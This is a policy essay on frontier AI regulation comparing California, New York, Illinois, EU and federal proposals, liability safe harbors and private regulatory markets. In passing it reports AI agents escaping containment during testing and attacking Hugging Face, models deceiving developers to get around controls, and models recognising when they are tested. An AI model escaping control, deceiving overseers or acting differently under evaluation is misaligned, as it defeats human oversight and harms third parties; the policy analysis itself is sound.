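Licensing and blocking powers both act mainly at release. When officials are unsure about a model, licensing keeps it in the laboratory until they approve it, whereas a blocking power allows its release unless they find a reason to stop it in time. Officials can also use a blocking power after release. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Neither tool works once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the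 trained model, because anyone may have kept a copy.

Limits on development apply earliest, and they are the only tools that can stop a dangerous ability from emerging. A law could, for example, cap the computing power used in training or require people to supervise research that AI systems carry out.

To prevent the Hugging Face attack, a law would have needed to regulate how developers contain models during testing, or which models they may train. Requiring a licence to release models would not have prevented it, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. A rule requiring tests before internal use might also have failed, since the agents escaped during a test.

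### The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers to include a way to shut down their models, and let the state sue if carelessness led to a catastrophe. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how later state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency. Newsom signed one of them, SB 53, in September 2025. It follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks them.

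New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of SB 53. Dunne thinks the three laws were probably coordinated on purpose (*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and sets extra duties for those it considers to pose a systemic risk.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Incident reports | Maximum penalty | Can a regulator stop a model? |
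|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; protect whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |
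| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Required | Civil penalties | No |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Normally models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, keep models secure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, it can have the model withdrawn from the EU market |

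The EU's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The deadlines of 2 to 15 days come from a code of practice that most leading developers signed but Meta refused to sign.

The American fines are tiny for the leading developers, which now earn tens of billions of dollars a year. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million, the level at which most of the duties begin, but only 0.002 percent for a company with $50 billion. Suppose the larger company's framework promises the $20 million test from the earlier example. Even if California is certain to catch it skipping the test, the company still saves $19 million if a court counts one violation. The court would have to count at least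 20 to wipe out the saving. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, so even a 1.4 percent chance of paying it would make the test worthwhile.

New York's legislature originally approved fines of $10 million and $30 million. Even the higher fine would have been less than 0.1 percent of the larger developers' revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that the governor's amendments then brought the law closer to California's. Companies also have reasons besides fines to obey. If a state found that a developer had broken its own safety promises, the finding would embarrass the developer and might help people who sue it.

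A more serious weakness is the narrow definition of an incident. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Losing control of a model, or having its weights stolen, counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would have had to report it only under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, and only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company's lawyers could plausibly have argued that this clause applied or that it didn't.

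SB 53 covers internal use better than the EU's rules, which apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market and so may not cover a research prototype. Under SB 53, a developer's framework must cover how it reviews risks before extensive internal use as well as before release, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

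John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three state laws, argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start. The technology changes too fast for detailed rules, and these laws hold developers to safety commitments they could otherwise quietly ignore. But a developer can avoid breaking its commitments by making weak ones. SB 53 also lets it change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days.

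*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, judges SB 53 by how much evidence it produces about AI risks, because lawmakers can use that evidence to write better laws later. It calls SB 53 a critical first step and credits it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. It also says California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, must make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and must prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the work of building better AI. These are large gaps in a system meant to verify what companies say. SB 53 had been in force for only ten months when the report appeared, so it is too early to say whether the law has made any developer more careful.

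California's suit against OpenAI suggests that SB 53 can do little on its own. The law provides for fines but gives no official the power to halt a model. The attorney general relied on older laws to ask for changes at OpenAI.

### The proposals in Congress

Three federal bills were under serious discussion in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares them with a draft that Anthropic circulated privately until Politico published it in October.

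| Proposal | Who examines the models | How the government can stop one | Limits on the pace of development | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | The regulator can block it | None | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Every advanced model needs approval before release | None | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block its release | The regulator can require them | Stay in force |
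| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | Some provisions on automated AI research | Mostly overridden |

The FRONTIER Act would add the least to what states already require, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Its first version, from July 2026, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the policy group Foundation for American Innovation, praised the bill as a whole. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock thought an earlier draft was the best federal framework yet, but that it would override state laws so broadly that it would do more harm than good. Representative Lori Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws alone, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican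 who led the first version with her, has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce licensing. Hashim and colleagues note that it would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does informally. A statute would be harder for a president to drop or to apply only to companies he dislikes.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test models before a company used them internally and before release. Models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would have to pay for unintended actions their models take against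 outsiders, which would help victims like Hugging Face. The draft has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, who wants developers "to show they’ve done their homework" before their models are widely used (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Anthropic's draft is the weakest on blocking a model. The government could ask a judge for a block only if the model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users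 and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model on the market. Bullock predicts that evaluators who need no licence will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits".

Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests first, but the company's dispute with the government over permitted uses also gave it a reason to distrust officials, so it might well want a judge involved. But Congress could let the regulator block a model at once, before a judge rules, and give the developer a quick appeal. This would protect the public during the case and still protect the company from an official with a grudge. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the draft's wording on state laws. The draft also has some good provisions, including one on containment failures, such as OpenAI's in July.

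Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed five principles that go well beyond what was leaked: risk assessments; testing and auditing; embedded evaluators (outsiders with employee-like access); a speed limit on AI that improves AI; and pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up). Amodei's suggested speed limit would have developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Parekh (2026).

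This wait would matter more as AI research gets faster. Suppose each new model takes 120 days to build and needs the previous model's help from the start. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by half, to 180 days. If AI later cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would triple the cycle to 90 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. But officials could easily check a fixed wait without measuring how capable a model is.

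### Speed, knowledge and reach

The usual objection to AI regulation is that it comes too late. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it included no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them as chatbots became popular. The Commission could not fine a developer of such a model until more than five years after the proposal. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If the cost of developing a leading model keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, leading models would by then cost about six and a half times as much as those Congress had in mind when it passed the act.

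Congress can write bills quickly but is slower to pass them. The FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to a formal bill in seven weeks, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, so its delay would matter less in an obvious crisis than for a danger that officials could find only through tests that had not yet started.

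Officials may also lack the expertise to judge what they receive. The Institute for Security and Technology argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that a rule requiring testing before release is only as good as the agency that does the testing, so CAISI would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every new model. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might do the testing faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Capitol Releases reports that Andrew Freedman of Fathom prefers competing private verifiers because he thinks the technology moves too fast for fixed rules. For catastrophic risks, the institute has the better argument, because a developer that chooses and pays its own verifier will be tempted to choose a lenient one.

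Governments will find it hard to hire because developers pay far more. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how few people understand both the law and the technology.

Regulators also depend on information from the companies they regulate. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do, and called for compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). An auditor who sees only the documents a company selects will miss much of what employees know, so evaluators inside the company would probably learn more. These evaluators would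 still have trouble with models that recognise when they are being tested.

A country can regulate the sales of foreign AI developers that want customers there. The EU can fine an American developer, and the United States could bar a Chinese one from selling there. But a foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no American office or customers can ignore American fines and orders. Limits on development apply to even fewer foreign developers, because they bind only companies that train models within the country. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He welcomes an incident reporting hotline that the White House has agreed to set up with China, though it cannot force anyone to stop developing AI.

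### What a legal minimum can still do

Hadfield and Freedman argue for a legal minimum that stops less careful competitors from undercutting a responsible developer, and the idea now has support in Congress. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomes offers by some AI companies to admit independent monitors, but wants the law to require this of every company. State laws may already provide part of this minimum. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the states' requirements are similar enough that they could become a national standard in practice.

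The race model from earlier can show how much a domestic law helps when some rivals are abroad. The leader is 0.2 ahead of a domestic rival, enmity is 0.5, and the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Suppose there is also a foreign rival 0.4 behind the leader, and a domestic law holds the leader and the domestic rival to a safety level of at least 0.8. The domestic rival can no longer win by taking more risk. The foreign rival could still overtake the leader by dropping its safety to just under 0.4, but it has no reason to, because winning that way would be worth just under 0.4 to it, and a win by the leader at safety 0.8 is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The leader can stay at 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent even though the law does not apply to the foreign rival.

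This result depends on how much the foreign rival minds losing. If it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, it will drop its safety to just under 0.4 and win. The chance of disaster is then 60 percent again, and the law has only changed which developer would cause it. Foreign competition is therefore a poor argument against all regulation, but it is a good reason to pay attention to the size of the lead and the hostility between governments.

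Weak early rules can also grow into strong ones. The US government began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft in 1926, partly because aviation companies wanted a law that would make the public trust flying. Thirty years later, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and Congress then created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration. In nuclear power, one federal commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. On this view, SB 53 is like the 1926 aviation law, in that its reports and frameworks may not prevent much now, but they give officials practice and legislators something to strengthen.

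Aviation regulators learned from hundreds of crashes, and after each one they could study the wreckage and correct the industry's practices. AI regulators may not have as many accidents to learn from before the first catastrophe, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that there will be plenty of near misses. It would make sense to widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover more of these before doing anything more ambitious. Even mature regulators rely on information from the companies they oversee. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

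### Failures of design and failures of will

Many of the weaknesses in today's laws exist because politicians chose them. Legislators could easily raise a fine from $1 million to 3 percent of revenue, the level the EU already uses. They could also require reports of break-ins that hurt nobody, or extend testing to models that a company uses only internally. American politicians knew about the tougher options and rejected many of them. Governors vetoed or weakened earlier, broader bills as too hard on the industry, and President Trump warned states not to regulate AI at all (Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). In mid-September, senators had three AI safety bills before them and expected none to move (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

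These are reasons to doubt Congress, but not to think that regulation cannot work. The politics may also be changing. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House may resist one (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

Other weaknesses would remain even if every legislator wanted a strict law. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a model would try to escape human control, so a licensing authority would either approve models it did not understand or refuse nearly all of them. Nobody has a good unit for measuring capability growth either, so a fixed waiting period or a cap on computing power would be easier to enforce than the SAFE AI Act's limits on that growth. A country's law cannot bind a foreign developer that does not want customers there.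 A rule could also make things worse, for example if companies split up or withhold information to avoid being covered.

The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act is partly practical and partly political. A new regulator has to hire people and agree on methods before it can test frontier models. But Congress could fund that work before it settles its arguments about licensing and state laws. If it gave CAISI the money and staff now, much of the 18 months' preparation could be done while the bill was still under debate.

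## Can legal rules themselves reward risky development?

Some legal rules could leave a developer better off if it takes more risk or knows less about its own models. More money and staff would help a regulator enforce weak rules, but would not fix rules that reward risk or ignorance. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is arguably a real example of this problem. Most of the other examples rest on arithmetic or on guesses about how companies will respond to laws that are less than a year old.

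### Safe harbors

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from legal claims if it meets stated conditions. Suppose the law requires developers to test a model before they release it, and a further precaution would cost $20 million and reduce the damages a developer expects to pay by $50 million. A developer that faces liability takes the precaution because it comes out $30 million ahead. But if a safe harbor gives full immunity to developers that pass the test, the developer will owe nothing after an accident either way, so it skips the precaution and saves $20 million. Victims then suffer an extra $50 million of harm on average, and society is $30 million worse off.

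Nobody has yet observed this calculated effect in AI. The calculation also assumes that victims can recover their losses in court. If they could recover only a third of the $50 million, the precaution would save the developer about $17 million, and the developer would skip it with or without a safe harbor. Immunity would then do no harm, and it might help if it persuaded companies to run a voluntary test. Safe harbors are therefore most dangerous where courts are already good at making developers pay for the harm they cause.

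In April 2026, an Illinois Senate subcommittee considered a very generous safe harbor in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Developers would not have been liable for "critical harms", defined as disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to involve a weapon of mass destruction, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human.

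To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on the model. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and security. A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it expected no material difference from a model it had already evaluated. A developer that qualified would still be liable for harm it caused intentionally or recklessly, but not for harm caused by mere carelessness.

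The $1 billion threshold could also have left a developer owing more if it limited the damage. Suppose a careless developer's agents escape and are on course to do $1.5 billion of damage. If nobody stops them, the harm is "critical" and the developer owes nothing. If its engineers stop them halfway, the damage is $750 million, the immunity does not apply, and the victims can sue for all of it. A company that deliberately let the agents run would lose its immunity, but even an honest company would have less reason to spend money beforehand on ways to stop them.

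OpenAI initiated the bill, according to Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*. OpenAI said this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm and still let people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, which it called a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported another that required safety plans and incident reports (Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Weil, who wants much stricter liability, told Munis that developers would get almost total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that fault usually does not matter when a company does something highly dangerous, and that victims would find it very hard to prove intent.

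The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. The last action in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* record is its return to the Assignments committee on 22 May. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that OpenAI seemed by then to be changing its position on state laws. Illinois did pass SB 315, which has a much narrower safe harbor. It lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard has matching duties on risk assessment and independent audits, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. The safe harbor does not give developers immunity from damages.

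### The argument in Washington

On 15 September, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI companies were asking for a liability exemption. He said Congress should refuse because the best way to guarantee safety was to make the companies liable for what they build. He repeated this on CNBC a week later, saying that companies could not warn of a 10 percent chance of extinction and also ask the government to relieve them of liability (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

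It is unclear whether anyone had asked the federal government for a liability exemption. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) gives two possible sources for the charge. OpenAI had supported the Illinois bill, which was a real request for immunity, but at the state level. Amodei had also asked in an essay for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". The waiver would apply to competition law and would not stop a victim of an AI accident from suing Anthropic. Bessent seems to have treated the two requests as the same.

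Bessent is right about full immunity, as the $20 million precaution shows. But refusing immunity only keeps the incentives that liability already provides, which are far too weak for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. He also said that the companies "can slow down any time they want to", but a company that slows down alone may lose its position to a rival that does not.

A legislature can reward testing by offering partial protection. In the example, the developer still buys the $20 million precaution if it has to pay more than 40 percent of the damages, since 40 percent of $50 million is $20 million. A law that halved damages for developers that passed the test would therefore reward testing and still give them a reason to do more. The safe harbor could instead protect them from fines but not from victims' claims, which would preserve the full incentive that liability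 creates.

### Private regulators that compete

Another way to repair a safe harbor is to keep raising the standard developers must meet. If the required test came to include the $20 million precaution, immunity would do no damage in this example. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies do this, with the government authorizing and overseeing them. Developers would volunteer for oversight and meet a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be immune from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. This immunity is narrower than the Illinois bill's because it covers only misuse, so it would not protect a developer whose own agents attacked a company like Hugging Face.

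Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a compulsory version called a regulatory market, which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government first decides what outcome it wants, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It then licenses several private regulators, which work out the tests and precautions needed to achieve that outcome. Every developer must choose one of these regulators and stay in good standing with it. A regulator can lose its licence if its methods fail to deliver the outcome.

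Hadfield thinks competition among private regulators would attract money and talent to inventing better tests, which governments struggle to do themselves. A partial precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. But it has a monopoly, so the government could hardly shut it down without disrupting the whole industry. With several private regulators, the government could credibly threaten to revoke the licence of any one of them.

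The obvious danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield accepts that the scheme depends on the government's ability to oversee the private regulators, but argues that this is easier than overseeing AI companies directly. Officials would have fewer companies to watch, and could demand whatever data they needed as a condition of the regulators' licences.

How regulators are paid may determine whether they are effective. Bova, Di Stefano and Han studied this in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) using evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators tend to copy the strategies that have worked best for others. They found that it is easy to choose a payment scheme that defeats the purpose of regulation, such as a bounty that pays private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour.

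Suppose thorough inspections cost a private regulator $2 million more than lax ones, and the government pays a $10 million bounty for each unsafe company a regulator catches. Companies learn which regulators are thorough, so they behave well under those and cut corners under the lax ones. Neither kind of regulator then earns bounties, because the thorough ones have nobody to catch and the lax ones barely look. But the lax ones still spend $2 million less, so over time they replace the thorough ones.

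Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every private regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. If the payment is $10 million, thoroughness costs an extra $2 million, and the government discovers half of these misses, a lax regulator can expect to make $5 million and a thorough one $8 million. The threat of losing a licence could work similarly, even if developers paid the fees.

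This result comes from a theoretical model, and no country has yet tried a regulatory market for AI on this scale. Real numbers would change the threshold, but with mine, the government must discover more than a fifth of the dangers that private regulators miss for thoroughness to be profitable. That is hard for catastrophic risks, because a missed danger may stay hidden for years. The government could get around this by giving private regulators some AI models with flaws its own researchers had planted, and checking which regulators found them.

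### When it is safer not to know

Under a fault rule, a developer can sometimes reduce its liability by not finding out how dangerous its systems are. A company that looks hard for problems creates records of what it found, and after an accident the victims' lawyers can demand those records. A memo that warned of the exact flaw is strong evidence of negligence, and if managers read it and did nothing, a jury may also award punitive damages.

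Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and the flaw would have a 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The average harm is then $20 million. A $5 million study would find the flaw if it existed, and fixing it would cost $50 million, so studying the model and fixing any flaw would cost $15 million on average, less than the harm. But if victims could prove fault only one time in ten when the developer hadn't done the study, skipping the study would cost the developer just $2 million on average, so it would skip it. A developer that did the study and found the flaw would have to fix it, because victims could use the report as evidence and would almost certainly win.

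There is little evidence that fear of lawsuits makes companies avoid looking for risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry that found "strategic overlooking of ‘uncomfortable knowledge’" before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. This shows that an industry can avoid looking at catastrophic risks, but not that fear of lawsuits was the reason. The paper also cites interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers in which good records of safety work appeared to reduce a nuclear operator's liability. Both effects are plausible, because records help a company that acted on what it found and hurt one that ignored it.

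Plaintiffs in the November 2026 AI lawsuits quote developers' own warnings against them, and company lawyers have surely noticed. No developer is known to have cancelled a safety test to avoid creating such evidence, though a company that did so would be unlikely to announce it. The Illinois bill would have given developers more reason to avoid learning about risks. Its immunity excluded recklessness, which usually means ignoring a known risk, so developers that knew least about the risks of their systems would have had the most secure protection.

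Courts can remove much of this incentive by treating a failure to look as negligence. In a 1932 American case, a court held tugboat owners liable for lost cargo because their boats had no working radios, which would have warned them of a storm. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but they were cheap compared with the cargo. If a court held the developer responsible for everything a reasonable study would have found, ignorance would cost it $20 million on average, more than the study. Strict liability would have the same effect, and courts would not have to decide what counts as a reasonable study. Regulators can also reward candour, as American aviation authorities do when they waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes, though the waiver should not cover victims' claims.

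### Promises that are easy to keep

Because the state laws punish a developer for breaking its own safety framework, its lawyers will prefer a promise to take "appropriate measures" over a promise to halt training when a model passes a particular test.

If a specific promise has a 5 percent chance of being broken by mistake each year, a $1 million fine costs the developer an average of $50,000 a year, which is too little to matter. If Congress raised the fine to 3 percent of revenue, the same promise would cost a developer with $50 billion in revenue an average of $75 million a year. Larger fines make a developer more careful to keep its promises but less willing to make any. A legislator who only increases the fines may therefore end up with frameworks that developers never break because they promise so little in them.

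This argument follows from how the penalties work, but the laws are too new for us to know how large the effect is. Under SB 3444, for example, a developer that broke its protocol before release would have lost its immunity, which could be worth billions of dollars after a disaster. But the protocol had to include only an "illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take" if a model crossed a danger threshold, and a protocol written in those terms would have been very hard to break.

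The law can remedy this by setting the minimum content of a framework. A regulator could require every framework to name the tests, the results that would trigger action, and the action itself. It could reject a vague framework and fine the developer as much as for breaching a clear one. Smaller penalties for self-reported breaches would also make developers less afraid to make specific promises.

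### Thresholds

A developer just above a law's computing or revenue threshold can escape the law's duties by dropping just below it. If those duties cost $10 million a year and a planned training run is 5 percent over the computing limit, shrinking the run may be cheaper.

If a developer shrinks its main training run to stay below a legal threshold and accepts a slightly weaker model, the law may have made things a little safer. The law rewards risk when the developer then regains the lost ability in a way the threshold does not measure, because it ends up with an equally dangerous model and no legal duties.

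Ball gives evidence that thresholds can miss dangerous models. Reasoning models, which get much of their ability from extra training after the main run, were among the most capable models when they appeared, but many thresholds written earlier would not have covered them. However, companies built these models because they worked well, and nobody has shown that the companies were trying to avoid the law. The leading developers, whose models are well over the thresholds, also have less reason to try this than companies close behind them.

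Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Ball expects any given ability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, partly because developers learn to achieve it with less computation. Next year, a model below the threshold may be able to do what only models above it can do now. Computing also gets cheaper, so more small companies cross the threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier.

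Ball proposes regulating the company instead of the model. Once a developer counts as a frontier developer, the rules would cover all its models, including small ones and those it uses only internally. A new company with one dangerous model might still escape these rules, so the law would also need some test of what a model can do. Another improvement would be to make crossing a threshold trigger only a duty to disclose, as in Hadfield's proposal for a national register. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, about the model's size, training data, abilities and test results. Few companies would redesign a model to avoid this disclosure, and heavier duties could then depend on what the government learned.

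### Who gains from compliance costs

Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors instead of protecting the public. Critics often accuse Anthropic of this. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing that Amodei wants, and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex compliance rules. He also thinks that restrictions on open models, whose weights anyone can download, would force businesses to buy from companies like Anthropic. Bessent made a similar charge at the September hearing.

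The usual reply is that the laws exempt small companies. Most duties in the American state laws apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the Illinois audit applies only to large frontier developers, so Miller's ten-person start-up would not have to pay for one.

This reply works for start-ups but not for medium-sized companies. If an audit and the related paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million and 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. Relative to revenue, the company trying to catch up pays 100 times as much. Even so, $5 million is small next to the cost of training a frontier model, which is a much higher barrier to entry than any of these laws. The reply is also weaker in Europe, where the duties depend mainly on computing power.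 Nobody seems to have measured how AI compliance costs affect competition.

Rules that protect the leading companies do not necessarily reward risk. In the race model, more teams usually meant more danger and a bigger lead allowed the leader to be safer, so a barrier to entry could reduce the risk of disaster. It would also reduce competition and give a few companies more power. Regulatory capture becomes a safety problem when the leading companies use their influence to weaken the rules for themselves. The clearest attempt in 2026 was OpenAI's support for SB 3444, which would have lowered OpenAI's liability.

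Legislators can keep the exemptions for small companies and have the government pay for the tests, so that a developer's ability to release a model does not depend on its wealth. They should be suspicious when a large developer asks for immunity, and somewhat less suspicious when it asks for duties that would cost it money.

### A buyer that punishes limits

Anthropic and the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 and later disagreed over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that when Anthropic refused to allow every lawful use of its models, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex".

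The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It normally uses this label for companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. The label stops defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the Pentagon.

The government relied on two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company could win in one court and lose in another. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals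 court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough reason to see a security risk in continuing to build the company's models into its systems. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

This mechanism has the most direct evidence, because a buyer did penalize a supplier over its limits. The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that an elected government, not a contractor, should decide which lawful weapons the military uses. It could have acted on that argument by ending the contract and buying from someone else. The designation went further, and other developers can now see that they may also lose business with other companies if they keep a limit.

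The case is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because nothing suggests that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's safety testing. Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract, which was worth about 0.25 percent of what the company raised in its share sale two months after the ruling. A smaller developer that depended on government work might well give up its limits. It is unknown whether any developer has done so because of this dispute.

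The government could use the same buying power to reward safety. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes giving developers with strong safety records priority in federal contracts and faster security clearances. Arbel also proposes tax credits for safety research and for businesses that use certified models. The research credits could backfire if companies relabelled ordinary research as safety work, because taxpayers would be paying to speed up the race. Arbel would rely on audits to prevent this and thinks elaborate cheating would not be worthwhile for companies. But companies may not need to cheat elaborately, since a lot of research makes models both more reliable and more capable.

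Procurement rewards will have little effect if the government can also blacklist a supplier for limiting how its models are used. Congress could restrict the supply-chain risk label to companies that might sabotage their products or that a foreign government might control. The Pentagon could still turn down any model whose terms it disliked, but it could no longer make its contractors do the same.

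## What can one developer commit to alone, and do such commitments hold?

A developer can limit itself without waiting for Congress or a large customer. Most frontier developers have published safety frameworks, and many of the promises in them are if-then commitments, under which the developer will take a named safety measure, or stop, if a model reaches a named capability. The developer gives up almost nothing when it makes such a promise, because no model has the capability yet. Keeping the promise requires a large sacrifice once a model gets close and rivals are only a few months behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both reached that point in 2026.

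### How a safety framework works

The process begins with a list of dangers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking a danger closely. The model must have a plausible route to causing the harm, and the relevant ability must be measurable. The harm must be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), not already possible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to undo.

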